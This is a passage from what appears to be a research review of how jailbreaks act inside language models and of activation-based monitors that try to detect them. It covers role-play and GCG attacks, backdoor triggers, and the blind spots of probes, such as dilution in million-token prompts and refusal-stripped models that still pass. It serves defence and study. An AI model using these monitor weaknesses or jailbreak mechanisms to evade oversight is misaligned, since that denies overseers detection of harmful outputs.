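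However, Wei and colleagues' rules against apologising set two parts of post-training against each other, so its total contribution need not fall and might rise. Role-play jailbreaks may work in the same way, because they consist of ordinary instructions, which post-training teaches the model to follow. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) placed harmful requests inside four role-play templates, including a military intelligence task and a red-team exercise. Models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the plain requests, depending on the model and benchmark. With role-play, refusal rates averaged over the templates fell to between 0% and 10.4%.

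They divided each template into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions about the task and the format of the answer. Adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 percentage points, and adding the persona to both raised it by only another 12.4 points. Much of the attack's effect therefore came from telling the model what to write, which suggests that the model's trained helpfulness helped the attack succeed.

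To find out what changed inside the models, Chowdhury and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and took the difference between their average activations. Let r be this difference for plain requests and δ the difference for requests inside a template. They computed

⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

where ⟨δ, r⟩ is the dot product of the two vectors and ‖r‖ the length of r. A value near 1 means that the template left the difference between harmful and harmless requests about as strong as before along the original direction, and a value near 0 means that little of it remained. For successful jailbreaks, the value in later layers was 0.75–0.80 on the tokens of the request itself but only 0.09–0.14 on the template tokens just before the answer. When the model still refused, the value on those last tokens was 0.26–0.30.

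For most of the models, the comparison also removed a system message, which might have affected the result. Gemma 2 9B had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern, with 0.80 on the request and 0.11 before the answer.

These values describe how the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and that separation could weaken without changing how much post-training adds overall. A further experiment on Llama 3.1 8B suggests that the relevant change can be small. Attention in each layer is split into parallel units called heads, and the model has 1,024 in total. When Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the outputs of three heads in one layer with those from the same prompt without the scenario, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 percentage points. TuCo sums what post-training adds across all layers, so it could easily miss a change that starts in three heads. Nuti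 and colleagues did not include role-play among their attacks.

### Making a harmful request look safe

A rival account is that the attack makes a harmful request look safe to the model, so the request doesn't trigger the behavior learned in safety training. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied this mostly in small transformers trained on artificial text. Each input combined an operation with something to perform it on, and some combinations were unsafe, just as "design" is safe when paired with "a bicycle" but not with "a bomb". The researchers first trained the models to carry out the operations, then to answer unsafe inputs with a fixed "null" token.

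Jain and colleagues compared the weights before and after this safety training. The change in the weights had a strong effect on unsafe inputs but almost none on safe inputs or successful jailbreaks. They checked parts of this account on Llama 2 and Llama 3, where the activations for safe and unsafe inputs also formed separate clusters.

If a jailbreak works by making a harmful request look harmless to the model, it should move the tuning contribution (TuCo) towards its value for a harmless request. That value may not be low, because the model still uses what it learned in post-training about answering as an assistant. A well-disguised request for a weapon could therefore have about the same TuCo as a request for a soup recipe.

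The evidence from ordinary language models is mixed. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that successful jailbreaks weakened the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction in most of the models tested. The drop was large in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. But the attacks that weakened the signal most, distractors and poems, were not the ones that succeeded most often.

An exploratory analysis in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that role-play and changes of tense left the harmfulness signal in place, while Base64, Morse code and reversed text erased it when the model could not decode them. A model that cannot decode a request is unlikely to give useful help with it, so some of these encodings may remove the signal without producing a working jailbreak.

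### Diverting attention

GCG strings seem to work by crowding out the harmful request. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) generated 1,200 strings against Gemma 2 2B, placed them after harmful requests, and traced their effect on the template tokens just before the answer. When they blocked attention from the string to those tokens, nearly every jailbreak failed. They also copied the attention outputs at those tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

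GCG strings contributed more than 1.5 times as much to the attention output at the last token as other suffixes, including handwritten jailbreak instructions. The harmful request's contribution almost disappeared, starting in the early layers.

TuCo is measured at that same last token. If little of the request reaches it, the post-training component could shrink because it has less to respond to. The pre-training component could also grow, because the base layers receive the same activations and may attend to the string just as strongly. Either change would lower TuCo, which would explain why it worked so well on GCG strings in Llama 2 7B. But handwritten attacks dominated the last token less, so the GCG results may not apply to them.

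### Refusal-escape directions

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, describe a jailbreak as a path through the space of possible inputs. A refusal-escape direction is a small change to the input's vectors that moves the model from refusing towards answering, while the model still interprets the request as harmful. In simplified notation, it is

R = P Jᵀ y

The vector y is the direction in the model's final activations that leads from refusing to answering. The matrix Jᵀ converts y into the change in the input that has the greatest effect along y, and P removes any part of that change that would alter the request's harmful meaning. If R is not zero, an attacker can push the model towards answering without disguising what the request is for. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model cannot both eliminate these directions completely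 and keep its intended behaviour on harmless inputs, unless the two requirements coincide.

They tested the account on five models and five attacks by gradually blending a refused request into a successful jailbreak. Almost all the movement towards answering was along R, but their method partly guarantees this result. They assumed that the harmful meaning lay in the input change that most affected the model's answer to the plain request, and this change has no component on tokens that the jailbreak adds. If a jailbreak keeps the request intact and only adds text around it, the method therefore counts the jailbreak's whole change to the input as preserving the meaning, even if the added text makes the request look harmless to the model.

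On this account, a jailbreak lowers the refusal signal but leaves the harmfulness signal in place. That gives no particular reason to expect the tuning contribution (TuCo) to fall, because TuCo measures size across thousands of directions and the refusal signal is only one of them.

### What each account predicts

The table lists the signals each account predicts at the end of the prompt. The TuCo entries are inferences, because the research behind the rival accounts did not measure TuCo.

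| How the jailbreak works | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal | TuCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training prevails over post-training | unclear | falls | falls |
| Instruction-following prevails over safety training | stays | falls | may stay the same or rise |
| The harmful request looks safe | falls | falls | close to that of a harmless chat request |
| An attack string diverts attention | falls at the last token | falls | probably falls |
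| The input moves along a refusal-escape direction | stays | falls | no clear prediction |

The refusal signal falls under all of these accounts, so a fall does not help to choose between them. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that the activations at the last token point much less strongly in the refusal direction when the prompt contains a jailbreak.

The harmfulness signal is more informative, and it differs between attacks. Chua and colleagues found that DAN, a persona prompt, suppressed the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact. This fits the accounts based on instruction-following and refusal-escape directions. Hiding the request in code suppressed both signals, as expected if the request looked safe. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, pushed the harmfulness signal below zero but activated the refusal signal, a combination that fits none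 of the rows.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether jailbreaks share a mechanism. The researchers applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes on the activations at the last prompt token to predict which attempts would succeed. When the test set contained the same kinds of attack as the training set, the probes were right at least 70% of the time in all five models, and over 80% in three. When the researchers left one kind of attack out of training and tested on it, average accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. If all jailbreaks worked by reducing post-training's influence in the same way, the probes should have transferred better.

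*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) also gives a reason to doubt measures based on size. Attack success correlated with changes in the paths by which the input affected the output (r = 0.461), but not detectably with suppression of safety features. This result may not hold for other attacks. The correlation and its p-value of 0.010 imply a sample of only about 30 prompt pairs, and both successful attacks the paper describes used a linking idea to lead the model from a harmless topic to a harmful one.

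The second premise therefore has fairly good support for GCG strings in some models. Translation and many-shot prompts also lowered TuCo, but there is no direct comparison of successful and failed jailbreaks for these prompts. The premise is untested for role-play, and there are specific reasons to expect it to fail there.

### Harmless inputs with low values

A monitor measures only one value of TuCo for each prompt. It can't determine how far an attack has lowered that value, because it has no version of the same prompt without the attack. A threshold can work only if harmless prompts nearly always score higher than jailbreaks.

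A harmless request in Swahili would probably have a low TuCo. TuCo differed sharply by language in the translation experiment even though all the requests were harmful, so the language itself must affect it. Nuti and colleagues favour the explanation that post-training covers languages like Swahili thinly, which would apply equally to harmless requests. In Llama 2 13B, a threshold low enough to avoid flagging harmless Swahili requests might miss many harmful English ones.

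In Gemma 7B, a single threshold for all languages would put Japanese speakers under the strictest scrutiny. Setting a separate threshold for each language would help, but developers would have to do it again for every model. Prompts that mix languages, which are common in translation and language teaching, would still be a problem.

Plain web text also has a low TuCo, and not only in the Llama models. When Nuti and colleagues compared 97-token excerpts from 1,000 web documents with chats, the AUC was 0.99 in both Vicuna models, 0.93 in Gemma 7B, and 0.98 and 0.89 in two versions of Mistral 7B. The difference was weak only in Zephyr Gemma 7B, at 0.63. A user who asks a model to continue an article or a story gives it similar input. A question or instruction after the pasted text might raise TuCo, since it is measured at the last token. The published AUCs do not compare jailbreaks with web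 text, so it is unclear whether any threshold could separate them.

Measuring only what safety training adds, without the rest of post-training, would probably make these false alarms more common. Jain and colleagues found that, in their models, the change from safety training had almost no effect on safe inputs and about as little on successful jailbreaks. A monitor that flagged a small safety contribution would therefore flag nearly every harmless request. To be useful, it would also need information that the request was harmful and should have triggered the safety training, which a harmfulness probe is meant to provide.

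### Timing

The evidence for the fourth premise is better. TuCo uses the last prompt token, so its value is available before the model generates anything, and the AUCs for successful jailbreaks come from these early values. Research on other signals also finds effects at this point. GCG strings have most of their effect at the template tokens just before the answer, and in role-play jailbreaks the difference between harmful and harmless requests has already weakened there.

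A reading taken at the end of the prompt can indicate the risk of a harmful answer, but not whether one will follow. In the test of successful jailbreaks, all eight completions of a prompt had the same TuCo value, even when some were refusals and others were not. Some useful signals also appear only during the answer. Chua and colleagues found that in DAN and PAIR attacks, the harmfulness signal, the refusal signal, or both were weak at the end of the prompt, but both became strong during the answer.

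Some attacks supply the opening of the answer, so the last input token is part of the answer rather than a template token. Base and post-trained models normally differ less after the first few tokens of an answer, so TuCo might be low at that point even when the supplied opening is harmless, as when a user asks the model to finish a half-written reply.

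## Other internal measures of departure from post-trained behaviour

TuCo summarises everything that post-training adds at the last token as a single magnitude. The role-play experiments suggest that a jailbreak can work through a change too small to affect that magnitude much. Other measures track direction, and some need no base model. Researchers developed most of them for other purposes, such as finding backdoors or keeping a chatbot in character, so the results apply to jailbreaks only indirectly.

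### Directions in the weight difference

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the weights instead of the activations. Both parts of a transformer layer, attention and the small neural network, end in a matrix W that turns an internal vector a into what that part adds to the residual stream. For each of these matrices they compute

ΔW = W_post − W_base

so that ΔW · a is the change in output for the same a. They then split ΔW by singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple ones:

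ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to inputs along v and writes to the residual stream along u, with strength σ. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the u vectors of the 20 strongest terms in each matrix, which gives 40 directions per layer.

They expect these directions to correspond to behaviours that the model learned in the extra training, partly because of how training changes a matrix. If a matrix is trained repeatedly on a single input v, the total change has the form wvᵀ, which has only one output direction, w. Learning a behaviour from similar inputs may therefore change the matrix's output mostly along a few directions.

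The monitor computes the cosine similarity between each token's activation h and each direction u:

cos(h, u) = ⟨h, u⟩ / (‖h‖ · ‖u‖)

During calibration on ordinary conversations, the method records the lowest and highest value along every direction, with separate ranges for user and assistant tokens. After calibration, it flags a conversation if any token's value falls more than 0.01 outside a range, then widens the range to include that value.

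Suppose u is (1, 0) and tokens in ordinary conversations have had cosine similarities with u between −0.3 and 0.4. The monitor flags a token with activation (3, 4), because its similarity is 3/5, or 0.6, and passes one with activation (0, 4), because its similarity is 0.

If ordinary conversations are independent draws from the same distribution, the newest of n has a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new maximum, so with t directions the false-positive rate is at most 2t/n. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and the monitor skips the last three, leaving 29 layers with 40 directions each, or 1,160 in total. After 45,000 conversations the bound is about 5%, or 10% with separate ranges for user and assistant tokens. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because of the 0.01 margin and because one odd conversation can fall outside many ranges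 at once.

### Backdoors, and why weakness looks normal

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor mainly on backdoored models, trained to comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contained a trigger, such as the word "BadMagic". In eight of nine set-ups, the monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations by the end of the answer. Its false-positive rate was below 1% on both ordinary chats and MMLU questions.

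In the ninth set-up, where any of three triggers worked, it flagged 66.67%, although the paper's summary gives 93% as the minimum. Zhong and Raghunathan blame this on two trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", that were common in the calibration chats. They repeated the test with rarer words and describe the results as much better. The share flagged from the prompt alone rose from 27.27% to 52.53%, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only to 69.70%.

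Most of these tests were easier than monitoring all of post-training, because in eight set-ups the "base" was Llama 2 7B Chat and ΔW contained only the changes from poisoning. The exception was a group of five models whose developers had poisoned the reinforcement learning that also taught them to refuse. For these models, the base was the pre-trained Llama 2 7B, and the monitor still flagged 99.81% of triggered conversations on average.

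Zhong and Raghunathan tested magnitude against direction on the same five models. For the magnitude measure, they ran the base and post-trained models separately and calculated the distance between their activations at the middle layer, just before the answer. This is close to OutputCo, but without dividing by the size of the base model's state. They flagged prompts whose distance was above a threshold that 1.4–1.8% of ordinary chats exceeded.

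| Model | Triggered requests flagged by weight directions | Triggered requests flagged by distance | Harmful requests without the trigger flagged by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| trojan1 | 98.72% | 97.44% | 38.98% |
| trojan2 | 100% | 96.49% | 84.66% |
| trojan3 | 100% | 11.50% | 71.57% |
| trojan4 | 100% | 51.76% | 73.48% |
| trojan5 | 100% | 19.81% | 69.65% |

In three of the five models, plain harmful requests, which the models had learned to refuse, produced unusually large distances more often than triggered requests did. Zhong and Raghunathan explain that safety training and poisoning both move the activations away from the base model's, so distance alone cannot distinguish them.

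The results are partly encouraging for TuCo. Plain harmful requests produced unusually large differences from the base model, as expected if refusing relies heavily on post-training. In trojan3, trojan4 and trojan5, the trigger that turned off refusal also made large differences less common. In trojan1 and trojan2, the trigger made them more common, because the poisoned behaviour itself came from post-training. A jailbreak that exploits trained behaviour, such as following instructions, might also make large differences more common.

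The weight-difference monitor has a different limitation. It flags unusually strong use of something the model learned in training, but a jailbreak that weakens safety training may not produce an extreme value. In the earlier example with a range of −0.3 to 0.4, if refusals score 0.4 and harmless answers score about 0, a jailbreak that prevents the refusal would move the score from 0.4 to about 0, in the middle of the range. The calibration chats also included real jailbreak attempts, so the monitor's normal range already covered some of them. Zhong and Raghunathan consider it an advantage that their method distinguishes planted backdoors from jailbreaks that work on any request.

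In another of their tests, the monitor responded to safety training that was at full strength. Developers had trained a version of Llama 3 8B with "circuit breakers", which scramble the model's internal states when it meets harmful content. The monitor flagged 95.42% of conversations about such content, with a false-positive rate of 0.90%. Among models trained to forget particular knowledge, it flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in one and 36.21% of questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity in another.

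Zhong and Raghunathan also removed the flagged directions from the circuit-breaker model's activations while it was answering. When they did this and supplied the opening of the answer, harmful requests succeeded 82.08% of the time. Supplying the opening alone never worked. This is direct evidence that weakening a few trained directions can disable a safety mechanism, though the researchers edited the activations rather than finding a prompt with the same effect.

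A monitor for weakened safety training could look for refusal directions that stay inactive on harmful requests, but it would also need a way to identify those requests. Llama 3.1 8B has some candidate directions. When Zhong and Raghunathan had GPT-5.1 describe the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each direction they studied in that model, 5.5% of the descriptions mentioned refusals.

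The method also depends on the base weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the post-trained weights without subtracting the base weights, detection stayed at 100% for trojan2 and trojan5 but fell to 7.35% for trojan1. The false-positive rate was about 10%, so the monitor did worse than chance on trojan1.

### The Assistant Axis

The directions in ΔW have no labels until someone examines what activates them. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead looked for a direction that represents how close a model is to its default assistant persona. They used three post-trained models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

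They asked each model to play 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost. Five instructions and 240 questions gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer was in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of the answers that were. They also recorded answers to the same questions without a role. At each layer, the axis is

v = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean of the role averages)

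With v scaled to length 1, the projection ⟨h, v⟩ gives the model's position on the axis. A high value means the model is close to the default assistant, and a low value means it is closer to the average role. Building the axis requires only the role-play answers and a model to judge them, without base weights or examples of harm.

A low value on the axis means the model has departed from its default persona, but not necessarily from its post-training. A model that plays a pirate on request is following an instruction, which it learned to do in post-training. Post-training also appears to have moved the models along a direction that already existed. Lu and colleagues repeated the role analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using the post-trained model's answers, and found nearly the same main directions. When they pushed base models towards the assistant end of the axis, the models more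 often described themselves as helpful professionals, such as therapists and consultants.

Other parts of the assistant's character come from post-training. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found that a preference for harmless over harmful tasks is small or near zero in base models and emerges through post-training. The preference also affects what the post-trained model predicts the user will write. A signal based on this preference might track safety training more closely than one based on the persona.

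### Drift and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model as the user. The models stayed near the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own consciousness. The content of the latest user message predicted the model's position well (R² of 0.53–0.77), but poorly predicted how far it had moved since its previous answer (R² of 0.10). An alarm based on this signal would therefore depend heavily on the content of the latest message.

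To test whether the position predicts harm, the researchers wrote 2,750 opening turns that gave the model a role and an unrelated question. They followed each with 440 harmful questions, one at a time, and compared the model's position in its first answer with the share of second answers that were harmful. The further the model was from the assistant end, the more often it gave harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39–0.52. The position accounted for about 15–27% of the variation in that share. Because it is measured before the harmful request, the warning would arrive early enough to act on.

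Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers in this test, but many models far from it were harmless too. The angel and demon personas were at similar distances, yet the demon gave harmful answers more often. This suggests that an alarm triggered by low values could have high recall but would also flag a lot of harmless role-play and fiction. Lu and colleagues did not measure recall or false-positive rates, and they leave monitoring in deployment to future work.

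In one case study, the projection recovered before the model had fully resumed refusing harmful requests. The user told Qwen 3 32B to act as an information broker who helps with insider trading, and the projection dropped as the model began to comply. Ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back to the normal range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, the model refused in only half of the repeated runs.

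### Capping the projection

The axis can also be used to change a model's behaviour. Persona jailbreaks, which tell a model to act as a character willing to help, produced harmful answers 65.3–88.5% of the time in the three models, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same questions without the jailbreak. Lu and colleagues reduced this by stopping the projection from falling below a fixed value τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

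If τ is 2 and the projection is 0.5, the minimum is −1.5, so the formula adds 1.5v and raises the projection to 2. If the projection is 3, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The method is called activation capping, although here it sets a lower limit on the projection.

They applied it to every token in eight layers of Qwen 3 32B and sixteen layers of Llama 3.3 70B, in the later half of each model. The best settings cut harmful answers to 1,100 persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without reducing overall performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the research, gives the reduction as roughly 50% in a summary for general readers.

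A 60% cut from the original success rates would still leave between a quarter and just over a third of these jailbreaks working. The researchers also chose the layers and the value of τ by comparing results on the same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so the results may be somewhat worse on new prompts. Still, the experiment is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the projection changed how often the models gave harmful answers. The axis therefore captures something that persona jailbreaks depend on.

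The value of τ that worked for capping would probably make a poor alarm threshold. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-play data, which was also close to the average for ordinary assistant answers. A monitor that flagged every projection below τ would therefore flag many ordinary answers. This matters less for capping, because a small correction to a harmless answer does little damage, while a false alarm may block the answer.

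### Base, tuned and refusal-stripped models

A jailbreak can leave a recognisable pattern in a model's activations without weakening any safety training. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, provide evidence for this by comparing models with and without safety training. They tested three base models, three instruction-tuned models, and a version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with its weights edited to remove refusals. They also included Mamba, which is not a transformer.

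At each layer, they stacked the activations for N prompts, each with T tokens and d numbers per token, into a three-dimensional array X. They then approximated it as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

X ≈ Σ aᵣ ∘ bᵣ ∘ cᵣ, for r = 1 to 20

In each pattern, aᵣ has one number per prompt, bᵣ one per token position, and cᵣ one per entry of the activation vector. The symbol ∘ means that every number in one vector multiplies every number in the others. Each prompt has 20 numbers, one from each aᵣ, that measure how strongly it shows each pattern. A small classifier trained on labelled examples uses these numbers to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts.

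Kadali and Papalexakis scored the classifiers by F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The scores were high in all eight models, and the two kinds of prompt were already separable in early layers.

The classifier was probably not detecting weakened safety training, because it would then have worked much less well in base models, which have no such training to weaken. Kadali and Papalexakis interpret the signal as adversarial intent. A simpler explanation is that the classifier recognises how jailbreaks are written. Most were handwritten and told the model to adopt a persona or ignore the rules. That wording could be enough to distinguish them from other prompts in an early layer of any language model. The labels also marked only whether a prompt was a jailbreak, not whether it worked.

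The size of the activations was much less informative. Averaged over prompts, it was broadly similar for jailbreaks and harmless prompts, with only small differences at particular layers and positions. This is only weak evidence about TuCo, because it concerns the size of the whole activation rather than the part that post-training contributes.

Kadali and Papalexakis also used the classifiers to interfere with jailbreaks in the refusal-stripped model. Whenever a layer's classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7, they skipped that layer. Of 100 jailbreaks, 78 then failed to produce harmful answers, while the answers to 6 of 100 harmless prompts were disrupted. Skipping only the attention part of those layers stopped 61 jailbreaks and disrupted the answers to 8 harmless prompts.

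A jailbreak was counted as stopped if the answer was incoherent, repetitive or cut short, so these figures do not mean that the model began refusing again. The results also include no count for the same model without skipping, so some of the 78 stopped jailbreaks might have failed anyway. Most of the 22 that still worked used personas or role-play. The test did not include optimised attacks such as GCG, and its jailbreaks came from the same collection as those in the training data.

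Some detectors of this kind need no labels. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) proposes a score based on how the uncertainty of the model's predictions, read from intermediate layers, changes from token to token. The score requires neither training nor base weights.

### Testing a whole model

The refusal-stripped model raises a different safety problem because someone has permanently changed its weights. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes AMS, a test for such changes. It uses 16 pairs of similar prompts for each of three concepts. In one pair, one prompt asks how to build an explosive device at home and the other asks how to build a birdhouse at home.

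AMS records the activation at each prompt's last token and takes the difference between the average harmful and the average harmless activation. It then projects every prompt onto this direction and computes

separation = (μ₊ − μ₋) / σ_pooled

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average projections of the harmful and harmless prompts and σ_pooled is their typical spread. A model passes if its separation is above 3.5. If a trusted copy of the model is available, a second test compares the two. It requires a cosine similarity above 0.8 between their directions and a change in separation of less than 20%.

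Messenger tested 14 models and measured how often each complied with 20 harmful requests. Two base models had separations of 0.69 and 0.48, while six of seven instruction-tuned models scored between 4.55 and 8.37. The seventh, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, scored 1.39 and complied 95% of the time. Across all 14 models, those with lower separation tended to comply more (r = −0.546). Messenger also set the thresholds on 13 models and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for each model. The thresholds put 10 of the 14 models in the right category.

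The scores are imprecise because each depends on only 16 pairs. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct scored 8.37, but resampling the pairs gave a 95% interval of 3.64 to 7.95, which excludes that score.

Two altered models passed the first test easily. A Gemma 2 9B with its refusal behaviour removed had a separation of 4.54 and complied with every request. Messenger reports that the second test detects this model, but the published figures for the selected layer meet both requirements, with a similarity of 0.83 and a change in separation of about 15%. The similarity fell to 0.70 in other layers, so a test that checked more layers could have detected it.

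The other model, DarkIdol, is a version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct further trained to remove its restrictions. Its separation was 5.45, close to the original's 5.67, and its direction was largely unchanged, yet its compliance rate was 97%. A strong harmfulness signal therefore does not mean that a model's safety training is still effective.

AMS cannot detect a jailbreak, because its score comes from a fixed set of prompts and does not depend on what a user types. Messenger explicitly excludes jailbreaks from its scope. AMS could still support a runtime monitor by checking, before deployment, that nobody has altered the model since its developers calibrated the monitor.

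### The measures side by side

Every measure in the table requires access to the model's activations. The fourth column lists what else each one needs.

| Measure | What it measures | Direction or magnitude | Further access or data | Tested as a monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuCo | Post-training's share of the layers' summed outputs at the last token | Magnitude | Base and post-trained weights | No, though its AUCs cover several kinds of jailbreak |
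| Distance from the base model (Zhong and Raghunathan) | Gap between the two models' activations at the middle layer | Magnitude | Base and post-trained weights, ordinary chats | Yes, on backdoors, with inconsistent results |
| Weight-difference directions (Zhong and Raghunathan) | Unusual alignment with the directions that training changed most | Direction | Base and post-trained weights, ordinary chats | Yes, on backdoors and content targeted by unlearning or circuit breakers, but not on jailbreaks |
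| Assistant Axis (Lu and colleagues) | Position between the default assistant and the average role | Position along one direction | Role-play answers labelled by another model | No, but capping reduced harm from persona jailbreaks |
| Layer-wise patterns (Kadali and Papalexakis) | Resemblance to known jailbreak prompts | Pattern across many directions | Labelled jailbreaks and harmless prompts | Yes, on handwritten jailbreaks |
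| AMS (Messenger) | How well a model separates harmful from harmless requests | Both | Paired prompts, and a trusted copy for the second test | No, it judges whole models |

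## Probes trained to recognise harmful exchanges

AI companies that monitor activations in deployment use a more direct method than TuCo or the Assistant Axis. They label exchanges as harmful or harmless and train a probe to tell the two apart. Google runs such probes on Gemini, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent. These probes can fail on inputs unlike their training examples.

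### A linear probe, step by step

The simplest probe is linear. For a single token it works like this:

1. Run the language model as usual and copy the token's activation h at one chosen layer.
2. Multiply each number in h by a learned weight, add up the products, and add a learned constant b. The result is the score s = ⟨w, h⟩ + b.
3. Turn the score into a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).
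4. Raise a flag if p is above the threshold.

For an activation of only two numbers, h = (3, −1), and a probe with weights w = (1.5, 0.5) and bias b = −2, the score is 4.5 − 0.5 − 2 = 2, which the sigmoid turns into 0.88. A monitor with a threshold of 0.8 would flag this token. In a real model h has thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

The weights come from labelled examples. With y = 1 for harmful and y = 0 for harmless, the usual training loss is the binary cross-entropy

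ℓ(s, y) = −y · log p − (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

If the example token is harmful, its loss is −log 0.88, or 0.13. If it is harmless, the loss is −log 0.12, or 2.13. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step in a direction that lowers the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to w is (p − y) · h, so for a harmful token a step of size 0.1 changes w to about (1.54, 0.49) and b to about −1.99. This raises the score from 2 to 2.13.

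Like the Assistant Axis, w is a direction in activation space. Lu and colleagues found their axis by subtracting one average from another. Probe training instead searches for the direction that best separates the labelled examples, so the result can reflect any regularity that helps separate them, including accidental ones. If the harmful examples happen to be shorter than the harmless ones, the probe may partly measure length.

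Some probes pass h through a small neural network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), before computing the score. An MLP probe can respond to combinations of features, for example by scoring a token highly only when the activation indicates both working exploit code and a named victim.

### From token scores to a verdict

A prompt of 2,000 tokens gives 2,000 scores, which the monitor has to reduce to one decision. In an invented example with two eight-token sequences, the harmful one scores 3 and 4 on its fourth and fifth tokens and −2 on the rest. The harmless one scores 4 on its fifth token by accident and −2 on the rest.

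| Rule | Harmful sequence | Harmless sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all scores | −0.63 | −1.25 |
| Maximum score | 4 | 4 |
| Highest mean of two neighbouring tokens | 3.5 | 1 |
| Highest value of a moving average | 2.31 | 1.06 |
| Attention | 1.44 | 0.5 |

The moving average in the fourth row starts at zero, and at each token it becomes half the new score plus half the previous average. Attention takes a weighted mean, with weights the probe computes from the activations. In the table, each high-scoring token has five times the weight of an ordinary one.

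Only the maximum fails to separate these two sequences, because a single high-scoring token is enough to raise it. The mean separates them here but would not in a longer text. If each sequence had 992 more harmless tokens scoring −2, the means would be −1.989 and −1.994, and ordinary variation between prompts would hide the difference. The rolling and moving averages are a compromise, since they leave out most of the text but still require the evidence to persist for more than one token.

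### A loss for harm in a few tokens

Training has a similar problem because annotators label whole passages as harmful, not individual words. Most words in a harmful passage are ones like "the" and "then". If training compares every token's score with the passage's label, it penalises the probe for giving those words low scores.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, introduced a loss that avoids most of this. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, use a version of it to train the Iris Cyber Probe (ICP), which Reflection AI built for its language model Beam. Each token in a passage gets a weight that depends on its current score:

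ω_t = exp(s_t/η) / Σ_u exp(s_u/η)

The loss for the passage is the weighted average of the token losses:

L = Σ_t ω_t · ℓ(s_t, y)

The temperature η controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. All tokens count equally when η is very large, and only the highest-scoring token counts as η approaches zero.

Suppose a passage has four tokens with scores −2, −2, −2 and 4, and η is 1. The last token then has over 99% of the weight. If the passage is harmful, the weighted loss is 0.03, compared with 1.60 for a plain average, so one high-scoring token is enough to bring the loss close to zero. If the passage is harmless, the weighted loss is 3.99, compared with 1.10, and training acts almost entirely on the one token that would have caused a false alarm. This weighting suits harm that shows in only a few tokens. It also matches deployment, where a probe that can raise a flag at any token effectively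 uses the maximum score.

ICP uses a temperature of 0.1, so a token whose score is 0.3 below the highest gets only about 5% of the top token's weight. Alfano and colleagues treat the weights as constants when they compute the gradient of the loss. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by changing how much each token counts instead of by scoring the tokens correctly.

### Gemini's probes and million-token prompts

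Kramár and colleagues found an extreme case of the averaging problem. They trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash with short prompts and conversations, then tested them on prompts close to the model's limit of about a million tokens. They made these long prompts by placing cyberattack requests at the beginning, middle or end of whole code repositories. A linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99.13% of the attacks.

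Attention should help, because the probe can learn to give harmful tokens more weight. The formula for one attention head is

f = Σ_j exp(⟨q, y_j⟩) · ⟨v, y_j⟩ / Σ_j exp(⟨q, y_j⟩)

where y_j is token j's activation after a small MLP, and q and v are learned vectors. The vector q determines how much a token counts and v determines its score. But an attention probe trained on short prompts still missed 87.88% of the long attacks.

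This happens because the denominator sums the weights of all the tokens. Suppose that 50 harmful tokens each have about 148 times the weight of a harmless one. In a prompt of 500 tokens, they hold 94% of the total weight. In a prompt of a million tokens, they hold only 0.7%, so the harmless tokens determine the result. The probe would need much more extreme weights, but training on short prompts does not require them.

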